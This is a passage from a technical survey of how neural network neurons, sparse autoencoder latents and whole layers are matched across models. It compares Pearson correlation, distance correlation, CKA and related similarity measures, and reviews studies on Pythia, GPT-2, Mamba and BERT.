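Any $\beta$ above 1 gives a share that falls with size, so the falling share is weak evidence for this model. The model also predicts that Rosetta neurons should become cleaner as networks grow while the others stay mixed, which is easier to test. In the Pythia models, the output weights of Rosetta neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens, but those of other neurons did not. For image models, the team asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron showed a single visual feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the rest.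 Both tests are indirect, and the team treats the results as evidence of trends, not exact measurements.

The team used the activations of a Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. Its $F_1$ score was 0.98. A neuron that also fires on JavaScript but isn't a Rosetta neuron scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The team then continued training a GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower is better. Perplexity was 3.02 with the Rosetta neuron's selection, 3.01 with the true JavaScript functions, 3.23 with the other neuron's selection and 3.59 with random selection. The experiment illustrates how selective a matched neuron can be, but it tested only one, so it doesn't show how selective they usually are.

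### Why so few neurons match

If only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons are measured as universal, either most neurons have no counterpart in other networks or the score fails to detect many counterparts that exist. A better score would help only in the second case.

The threshold and the baseline both affect the figure. In the study of training, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the share from 2.4% to 11.3%. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that GPT-2 medium's smaller share could come from the baseline. A larger model has more random mixtures to choose from. If the best mixture improves faster with size than the best real neuron, the excess over the baseline shrinks even when the real matches are just as good. Using a fixed baseline for every size would separate the two effects.

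This is a fair objection to the comparison between the two GPT-2 models, but size alone doesn't explain the numbers. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the baselines of Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium had almost identical distributions, although GPT-2 medium has nearly three times as many neurons. The share of Rosetta neurons also falls with size, even though the method for finding them subtracts no baseline.

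A separate limitation of Pearson correlation is that it measures only linear relations. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) shows how much this can matter for whole representations. The paper used networks with random weights to make the relation between pairs of representations increasingly nonlinear. Its own score, which approximates normalised mutual information, stayed above 0.75, while other scores, including some nonlinear ones, fell below 0.5 in the most nonlinear case. If the neurons of two GPT-2 models were related in such ways, Pearson correlation would miss many of the matches.

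*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* acknowledges a drawback of a score that ignores every nonlinear transformation. Two representations can score highly whatever the transformation between them, so the score reveals less about whether they have the same geometry. The paper also lists distance correlation among the measures that nonlinearity affects, so replacing Pearson correlation with distance correlation would not remove the effect of nonlinearity.

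For example, suppose two neurons in different networks depend on the same standard normal variable $z$ but have different biases, so one outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$. The first is active on half the inputs and the second on 2.3% of them.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.44 |
| Distance correlation | 0.39 |
| Spearman, with average ranks for ties | 0.28 |

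Two neurons could plausibly be related by a curve like this one, and its Pearson score is the highest of the three. Chatterjee's coefficient would detect the relation, because the first neuron's activation determines the second's. It is less clear whether the two neurons should count as the same unit, because they behave so differently on ordinary inputs.

The neurons that fail to match provide the strongest evidence that the networks themselves differ. Their inputs are close to normally distributed, as you would expect if each neuron combines many features. Two networks can combine the same features differently, and then no pairwise score will be high. If two neurons' inputs are jointly normal, they also have no nonlinear relation for another measure to detect, although each input can be normal without the pair being jointly normal.

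The low share probably reflects the networks more than the linearity of the score. Even at the most lenient threshold, about 89% of GPT-2 small's neurons were not universal, and a nonlinear measure would have to reclassify a great many of them to change this conclusion. The precise figure of 1 to 5%, however, depends on the threshold, the baseline and the signed score, so it is better quoted with all three than as a fact about GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

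### The missing comparison with distance correlation

No published experiment appears to compare Pearson correlation with distance correlation or rank correlation for matching the neurons of two language or vision models. The closest work on matching between networks is the 2015 mutual information check, which reports only how the best pairs changed.

*DORA* (2022) does use rank correlation on the units of vision networks, but for another purpose. It compares units within a single network to find those that behave unlike the rest. Its distance between two units is

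$$d_S = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho_s}$$

where $\rho_s$ is their Spearman correlation. The distance is 0 for units that rank the inputs identically and 1 for units that rank them in opposite orders. The paper values Spearman correlation because outliers affect it less. An example in the same paper shows what this can cost. In the image classifier ResNet18, the output unit for Siberian huskies reached its most extreme activations on pictures of several dogs, which belong to the class "dogsled", and it also scored snowy backgrounds highly. Those extreme activations say a lot about what the unit responds to, and ranking discards how extreme they are.

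A simple, direct test would be to take the 97,051 neurons in GPT-2 medium that were not universal, use distance correlation to search for their partners on one set of documents, and rescore the best candidates on another. The rotated baseline would also need to be computed with distance correlation. For jointly normal units, distance correlation is never higher than the absolute Pearson correlation, so a neuron for which it is much higher is worth plotting against its partner. The plot would show whether the two follow a common curve or are only inactive on the same inputs. If few neurons showed this gap, the case against Pearson correlation would be weak. Rank correlation would probably find fewer matches than Pearson among the known universal neurons, because they are rarely active and their background values can dominate the ranks.

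### Whether matched neurons matter to behaviour

A neuron can have a counterpart in every network and still have little effect on its own network's output. Researchers usually test this with ablation, which means switching neurons off and measuring how the output changes.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* ablated all universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then recorded the increase in loss and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Both were substantial. The paper reports that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little, at every checkpoint and in every model. It concludes that universal neurons are core parts of what the model has learned.

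Taken literally, the second result means that GPT-2 small works almost normally with about 94% of these neurons switched off. That would be very surprising and needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. The paper elsewhere calls the non-universal neurons a "control", so the experiment may have used a smaller group than the description suggests.

Even if the result is correct, these neurons may be important for reasons other than their universality. Universal neurons usually have larger weights than others in their layer, so removing one takes away a larger signal. The effect was also far greater in the first layer than in any other. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in the first two layers often identify individual words, in effect adding to the model's word embeddings, and every later layer depends on that information. A fairer control would remove an equal number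 of non-universal neurons from the same layer, with similar weights and rates of activity.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on single neurons instead. In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, they noticed a neuron with very large output weights and almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. They fixed its activation at a series of values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers for comparison. Higher values made the model's predictions much less certain but left the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. The neuron works through layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before the output. Its large weights increase the total size of the activations, so the rescaling shrinks everything else, including the differences between tokens. A neuron in the previous layer, with nearly opposite output weights, made the predictions more certain. GPT-2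 small has a similar pair.

Another neuron, in an earlier layer, can partly switch off an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text. The neuron makes the head attend to the start-of-text token, from which the head copies very little. When the team removed the neuron's contribution, the head attended less to that token and its output grew.

These experiments show that single neurons can have specific effects. But the team found the first neuron by its weights and the second by a score computed from weights, so neither result shows that a high activation match predicts an important role. The team also warns that fixing a neuron at artificial values doesn't prove that the model uses it to control its confidence. In some cases, a higher activation made the predictions more certain instead of less.

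To show that two matched neurons have the same function, researchers would need to ablate each one in its own network and check whether the two networks' predictions change on the same tokens and in the same direction. The ablations so far compare groups of neurons within a network, so they can show that matched neurons are important, but not that the two neurons in a pair are important for the same reason.

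## Experiments that match sparse autoencoder features

Most GPT-2 neurons have no close counterpart in another GPT-2, probably because each neuron responds to a mix of features and the mixes differ between networks. Researchers therefore tried matching sparse autoencoder latents, hoping that each one represents a single feature. Latents match across networks far more often than neurons do. But even two autoencoders trained on the same network learn many latents that don't match, so a latent may lack a match because the autoencoders differ, not because the networks do.

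### How superposition lowers a matching score

Suppose two layers represent the same independent features, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each neuron in layer A sums two features, in the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while each neuron in layer B sums the pairs (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. A neuron shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other layer, so no correlation between them is above 0.5, even though the layers represent the same features.

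Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the general rule. Let $Z$ hold the features' values on each input, and write the two layers' activations as $Y_a = ZA_a$ and $Y_b = ZA_b$, where each column of $A_a$ or $A_b$ holds one neuron's mixing weights. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and every column has length 1, the correlations between the two layers' neurons are the entries of $A_a^{\top}A_b$. The best one-to-one matching then has a mean correlation of 1 only if both matrices have the same columns in some order. If a method recovered the features exactly from each layer, matching those features instead of the neurons would give a mean correlation of 1.

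The team tested this on pairs of toy networks that represent 64 sparse features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks trained from different seeds combined their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a similar combination of features. Replacing the neurons with sparse autoencoder latents raised the soft matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

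Results on real image classifiers were mostly similar. Latents scored higher than neurons in both layers tested in a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but lower in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer's features were already fairly separate, so the autoencoders' errors lowered the scores more than the added separation raised them. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the team can't rule out that the autoencoders raised the scores by constructing new representations.

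Errors from two autoencoders can also add up. In linear regression, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons.

### Activations or weights

Researchers can compare latents by their activations on shared inputs, as they do with neurons, or by the autoencoders' weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which helps determine when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activations when it fires. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

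Comparing weights requires no data, and high scores rarely arise by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with it. But both autoencoders must be trained on activations from the same space, which normally means the same layer of the same network. Pythia-70m's layers have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160m's have 768, so the cosine between their latents is undefined. Networks of equal width trained from different seeds don't share an activation space either.

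Even within one network, two latents can share a direction but fire on different inputs. Peng and colleagues compared latents that respond to words starting with "a". In an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, one latent had almost the same direction as the "a" latent in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. Both fired on every word starting with "ah". On words starting with "ab", the larger autoencoder's latent fired 95% of the time and the smaller one's only 24%, because the smaller autoencoder had a separate "ab" latent that already included part of the "a" direction. Matching by a cosine threshold would pair the two "a" latents despite this difference.

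The same study measured both kinds of similarity on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. It counted a latent in a 4,096-latent autoencoder as persistent if the latent had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of five larger autoencoders. It matched latents one-to-one, maximising the number of pairs.

| Embedding model | Persistent by decoder cosine | Persistent by activation correlation |
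|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72.6% | 59.7% |
| Nemotron | 69.4% | 66.4% |

The two scores broadly agree on how much persists, though a cosine of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7 aren't equally strict.

### Seed dependence within one network

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder cosines and once by decoder cosines. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

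For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M. In an earlier write-up, EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reported 53% for a pair of the same size on the same layer of Pythia-160M. EleutherAI chose the 0.7 threshold because it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

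Training more autoencoders produced counterparts for some of the remaining latents, but not all. With two seeds on Pythia-160M, 58% of latents appeared in only one autoencoder; with nine seeds, about 35% did. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could usually tell which texts activated it. Its assigned partner in another autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and a different meaning.

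The share also depends on the autoencoder's design. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, using smaller ReLU autoencoders. One-to-one matching and taking the nearest latent gave almost the same share, so the matching rule doesn't explain the low figures.

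A shared seed can have the opposite effect and make latents look more universal than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Positive results from matching Gemma Scope latents across layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than the 42% on Pythia-160M, but the GPT-2 autoencoders had half as many latents and the matching used only decoder weights. Most latents reappeared in either almost every run or almost none.

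The unstable latents, which almost never reappeared, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. The team switched off random groups of each kind, removing four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower firing rate. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones.

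Unstable latents aren't just noise, though. As a group, their decoder directions lie mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, and this part is similar from run to run. Each autoencoder seems to divide it up differently. For example, suppose one run has three latents along the coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, and another run has three along these directions:

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

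The latents in the two runs span exactly the same space, but no latent in one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. In a case like this, a pairwise score correctly shows that the latents differ but does not show that they span the same space.

### Measuring consistency with an average

A less pessimistic figure comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Instead of counting latents above a threshold, they average the cosines of the best one-to-one matching $M$. For two autoencoders with decoder directions $a_i$ and $b_j$ and $n$ latents each, their mean correlation coefficient is

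$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

Despite its name, the measure doesn't involve activations. TopK autoencoders trained on language model activations scored about 0.80. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% found on Llama, because 0.80 is an average and 30% is the share of latents above a threshold. For example, if 70% of latents scored 0.95 and the rest scored 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of latents had no match.

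Song and colleagues also offer a reason to expect agreement. If every input is an exact combination of at most $k$ features and the data are varied enough, two TopK autoencoders that reconstruct the data perfectly must learn the same directions, up to order and scale. Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, and no one can check whether the data are varied enough without knowing the true features.

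In a synthetic test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 against the true directions and standard ReLU autoencoders scored 0.63. Two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 by this measure, so the standard autoencoders may have recovered almost nothing. The test may have been unfair to them, because the synthetic features took both negative and positive values and a ReLU latent can track only one sign. On GPT-2 activations, however, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones.

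Autoencoders can recover the true features well without agreeing closely with each other. When they had twice as many latents as there were true features, they scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. With spare latents, several can match the same true feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones. Low agreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoders failed to find real features. Song and colleagues point out that high agreement doesn't prove that explanations based on the latents are faithful to the network.

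Peng and colleagues have a theory that is consistent with both stable and unstable latents. They suppose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, and prove, under idealised conditions, that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. Most of a small autoencoder's latents should then reappear in larger ones, and about 70% did when matched by decoder direction. But 70% of the small autoencoder's 4,096 latents is fewer than 3,000, which is about 2% of the number in the largest autoencoder. Most of a large autoencoder's latents could therefore still depend on the seed.

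They also tested whether latents persist when the training data change. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their decoder directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Latents that fired often in both datasets were the most likely to match.

### Matching latents across networks

When the networks differ, activations are the natural basis for matching features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The team compared autoencoder latents partly because Mamba has no real equivalent of a transformer's neurons. They trained ReLU autoencoders with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest Pearson correlation, measured over one million tokens,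 with any latent in any Mamba layer.

They repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model. The table shows the average best correlation.

| What the Pythia latents were compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same model | 0.806 |
| Autoencoders on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
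| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.681 |

A random autoencoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity would have an average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Neurons matched much less well between the two models, averaging 0.291.

Retraining only the autoencoders produced about 60% of the gap between a perfect 1 and Mamba's average of 0.681. Changing the language model's seed lowered the average by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowered it by another 0.04. The 0.681 average may therefore understate how similar the models are. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, and partners were usually at a similar relative depth.

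Each latent could be matched to any of nearly 590,000 candidates, and several latents could share the same match. A one-to-one rule would be stricter. When Peng and colleagues matched latents between their Gemini and Nemotron autoencoders, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (roughly 8%) had a match with a correlation of 0.7 or above. For Pythia and Mamba, Wang and colleagues found that more than 55% of latents had a match with a correlation above 0.7. The matching rules explain at most part of this difference, because the autoencoders also differed in size and design, and the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models represent whole texts instead of tokens.

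Wang and colleagues noticed that some pairs of features with lower correlations seemed to match just as well in meaning, which they attribute to the features' complexity. A feature for a fixed phrase is easy to reproduce exactly, whereas two features for an abstract idea can disagree on many borderline cases.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether the latents in two models have similar relations to one another, even if individual latents differ. It first pairs each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlate with it most. It then compares the two sets of decoder directions with measures that rotation doesn't affect. One of these is the correlation between the distances among latents in one model and the distances among their partners in the other. For instance,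 if the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other.

They compared models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families and found high similarity between middle layers, well above random pairings. But before comparing the spaces, they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens. In the main results they also removed cases where several latents shared a partner. These filters raised the scores, and keeping only pairs that agree also makes a random pairing easier to beat. The results are evidence that latents that already match have similar geometry, but they don't show how much of either model those latents cover.

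### High cosines and failed transfer

If two networks have the same latents, an autoencoder trained on one should also work on the other. McCann (2026) tried this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* with nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, and described the results in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

The models looked almost identical by decoder cosine. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a partner in another model's autoencoder with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. But when McCann applied one model's autoencoder to another model's activations, the explained variance was negative in most of the network, which means that the autoencoder did worse than always predicting the average activation.

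He then ran two models on the same inputs and found the rotation or reflection that brought their activations closest together:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I}\lVert A_N O - A_1\rVert_F$$

Here $A_1$ holds the activations of the model on which the autoencoder was trained and $A_N$ holds the other model's, both with their means subtracted. The formula minimises the total squared difference between them after rotation. When $R$ was applied to the second model's activations, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. The rotation changed the axes as much as a random rotation would.

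These findings are hard to reconcile. If the spaces differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions should differ by the same rotation, and the best cosine for a typical latent should be about 0.2, not 0.9. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same weights and training changed their decoders very little. McCann trained them on samples of 65,536 tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used eight billion. One could test this explanation by comparing each decoder with its starting weights, or by repeating the experiment with different starting weights and much more data.

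The successful reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a small transformer trained on bracket matching, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it explained 94 to 98% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without its latents representing the right features. A better test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia-70m, the average correlation of a latent's activations across models was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so the rotation recovers only a limited part of the correspondence.

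McCann is right to warn that decoder cosines between separately trained networks aren't evidence of shared features unless the activation spaces have first been aligned. But the criticism applies to less of the earlier work than McCann's forum post suggests. Bricken et al. and Wang et al. matched latents across models by activation, and Lan et al. did the same before using measures that ignore rotation. The seed studies compared autoencoders trained on the same network, so the axes were already the same. Researchers who have run two networks on shared inputs to find the rotation that aligns them can also compare activations directly.

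### What a nonlinear score could add

These studies matched latents using Pearson correlation for activations and cosine similarity for weights. None appears to have used distance correlation, rank correlation or mutual information.

There is less to gain from using a nonlinear score on sparse autoencoder latents than on neurons, because latents are zero on nearly every input. If we record only whether each latent fires, distance correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation. A nonlinear score can therefore differ from Pearson correlation only because of how strongly the latents fire, and mostly on the few tokens where both are active.

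For example, suppose two latents fire on exactly the same 0.4% of tokens, and the first one's positive activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores for three ways the second latent's activations could depend on the first's.

| Second latent's activation when both fire | Pearson | Distance correlation | Spearman, tied ranks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the first's | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
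| Unrelated to the first's, with the same spread | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 minus the first's | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Distance correlation does not improve on Pearson correlation for the curved relation, where Pearson is already high. It gives higher scores than Pearson to the other two pairs, whose features fire on the same tokens but with strengths that don't match. At a threshold of 0.7, it would accept the pair in which one feature fires more weakly as the other fires more strongly. The strengths barely affect Spearman correlation, because the jump in rank from zero to any positive value is much larger than the differences in rank among active tokens.

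A nonlinear score could be more useful if researchers treat the zeros separately, as Arends and colleagues do, and apply the score only to tokens where both latents fire. A latent with a firing rate of 0.18% activates about 1,800 times in a million tokens, which is plenty, but much rarer latents need a larger sample.

Distance correlation may be more useful for comparing groups of latents, especially unstable ones that don't match individually. One could take a cluster of unstable latents from each run and compute the distance correlation between the clusters, using other clusters of the same size and similar firing rates as a baseline.

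## Comparing whole layers with distance correlation

Two groups of latents can span the same space even when no latent in one group matches a latent in the other. Whole layers can agree in the same way, and distance correlation can measure this agreement between layers of any width.

### Distances between activation patterns

An input's activation pattern in a layer is the list of values that all the layer's units take on that input. For a layer with $p$ units, the distance between inputs $k$ and $l$ is the Euclidean distance between their patterns:

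$$a_{kl} = \lVert \mathbf x_k - \mathbf x_l\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p}(x_{kj}-x_{lj})^2}$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as for single units. With $n$ inputs, each layer gives an $n\times n$ table of distances, so layers of 512 and 768 units give tables of the same size.

Suppose layer A has two on/off units, and four inputs give the patterns (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Layer B is the same layer rotated by 45 degrees and mirrored, so the same inputs give (0, 0), (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). The distance between any two patterns is the same in both layers, so the layers have a distance correlation of 1. But each unit in A has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each unit in B, and a distance correlation of 0.67.

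The gap widens with more units. If you randomly rotate a layer of 512 uncorrelated units with equal variance, the distance correlation between the original and rotated layers is still 1, but a typical unit's strongest correlation with any unit in the rotated copy is only about 0.14.

A perfect score has an exact meaning. Székely and Rizzo state that if the sample distance correlation is 1, then one layer's activations $\mathbf Y$ and the other's $\mathbf X$ satisfy

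$$\mathbf Y = \mathbf a + b\,\mathbf X R$$

where $\mathbf a$ is a constant shift, $b$ is a nonzero number and $R$ is a rotation or reflection. It would therefore be wrong to read a value near 1 as a sign of some monotone relation. If each unit in B were the cube of a unit in A, the relation would be monotone, but the score would be below 1. In the rotation example the score is 1, although no unit in B is a function of any single unit in A.

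### What each measure ignores

Three other methods are common for comparing layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities between inputs instead of distances. With a linear kernel, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their patterns. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks and showed that it can also be written in terms of units:

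$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{cov}(x_i,y_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{cov}(x_i,x_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{cov}(y_i,y_j)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are single units of the two layers. The numerator adds up the squared covariance of every pair, so a few well-matched pairs can give the same total as many moderately matched ones. If B were an exact copy of A in the four-input example, two of the four pairs would have a covariance of 0.25 and the other two 0. After the rotation, all four covariances are about 0.18 or −0.18. The squares add up to 0.125 in both cases.

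Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, makes a table of dissimilarities between inputs for each layer and correlates the above-diagonal entries of two layers' tables. With Euclidean distances, this is close to distance correlation without the double centring. Other versions use one minus the Pearson correlation between a layer's activation patterns for two inputs. These versions are sensitive to rotation because Pearson correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over the units, which changes when the layer rotates.

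Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the average correlation across all the pairs.

The table shows the measures applied to the four-input layer and two altered copies of it. One copy is rotated as before, and the other has one unit's activations tripled. Shifting a layer's activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change any of the measures.

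| Measure | What else it ignores | Rotated copy | One unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | rotation | 1 | 0.92 |
| Linear CKA | rotation | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation | rotation | 1 | 0.56 |
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Mean correlation of the best one-to-one match | order of the units, scale of each unit | 0.71 | 1 |

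### The case against ignoring every linear map

Invertible linear maps can change CKA. Tripling one unit, for example, lowers linear CKA to 0.78. Zhen and colleagues mistakenly list these maps among the changes that don't affect CKA, and they cite Kornblith and colleagues, who argue that a good measure should not be invariant to them.

They prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. If two layers' activation matrices both have rank equal to the number of inputs, some invertible matrix turns one into the other, so the measure must give both layers the same score with any third layer. For example, canonical correlation analysis would find a perfect relation between two layers of 512 units on 500 images, even if all the activations were random noise.

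They also point out that training is sensitive to linear maps. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and these directions are similar in networks trained from different seeds. A measure that treats all directions equally ignores this similarity.

The opposing argument is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights, so the map need not change what the network computes. This argument has some force for ReLU networks, where each unit's scale is arbitrary. If two such networks differed only in the scale of one unit, distance correlation and CKA would still show a difference. Standardising every unit first would fix this, but the score would then depend on the choice of axes. Kornblith and colleagues note that a measure can't ignore both rotations and the scale of each unit without ignoring every invertible linear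 map.

### Directions and inputs that dominate

Linear CKA gives heavy weight to the directions in which a layer varies most. Suppose a layer has one direction with a standard deviation of 10 and 99 directions with a standard deviation of 1. Deleting the 99 smaller ones removes about half of the total variance, but the CKA between the original layer and what is left is 0.995, even if the deleted directions carried a hundred subtle features.

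Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. For each measure, they recorded how many components they had to delete before the measured difference was larger than the difference from retraining the model with another seed. For CKA, it was 97% of the components. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

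A single extreme input can also dominate the comparison. If one token produces enormous activations in both networks, its distances to the other inputs are much larger than the distances among those inputs. As the token's distances grow, distance correlation, linear CKA and RSA with Pearson correlation all approach 1, regardless of the other inputs. Double centring doesn't prevent this. RSA with Spearman correlation is much less affected, because the extreme token appears in only a small share of the pairs. Excluding the start-of-sequence token therefore makes sense when comparing layers of language models too.

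### Whether the choice of measure matters

Ding and colleagues also tested whether layers that a measure rates as different come from networks that behave differently. They collected many versions of a layer and took the one with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference. Across the versions, they computed the rank correlation between distance from the reference and how much less accurate they were. The measures were CKA, PWCCA (a weighted form of canonical correlation) and the Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The table gives Spearman correlations for the language models.

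| What varied | Behaviour tested | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth, pretraining seed | classifier trained on the layer | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Components deleted, pretraining seed | classifier trained on the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy on unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
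| Both seeds | accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No measure was best on every test. PWCCA did worst when depth varied because it is too sensitive to the random seed. In one comparison, it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes narrowly had the highest average (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). On the last two tests, none of the measures was very informative about behaviour.

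This test did not include distance correlation, but on wide layers it should resemble linear CKA. For a layer of 512 independent standard normal units, the distances between activations for different inputs average about 32, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over such a narrow range, distance is almost a linear function of squared distance, and centring the squared distances gives −2 times the centred dot products that linear CKA uses. The square of the distance correlation is therefore nearly equal to linear CKA, provided both are corrected for small-sample bias.

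Distance correlation can therefore miss curved relations between whole layers, even though it detects them easily between two single units. If each of B's 512 units were the square of the matching unit in A, every covariance between the two layers would be zero. Linear CKA would also be zero, and distance correlation would be nearly zero. Trained layers usually have a few dominant directions, so their distances vary more, and distance correlation may keep some of its sensitivity to curves.

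Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, put CKA and squared distance correlation into one framework and built new versions of both. They start from a layer's centred table $C$ and turn it into the transition matrix of a random walk between inputs:

$$P = \tfrac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top} + \alpha C$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\alpha$ is the largest number for which no entry of $P$ is negative. Each row of $P$ sums to 1, so its entries can serve as the probabilities that a random walk moves from one input to the others. The matrix $P^t$ gives the probabilities for $t$ steps and is meant to show the layer's geometry on a coarser scale.

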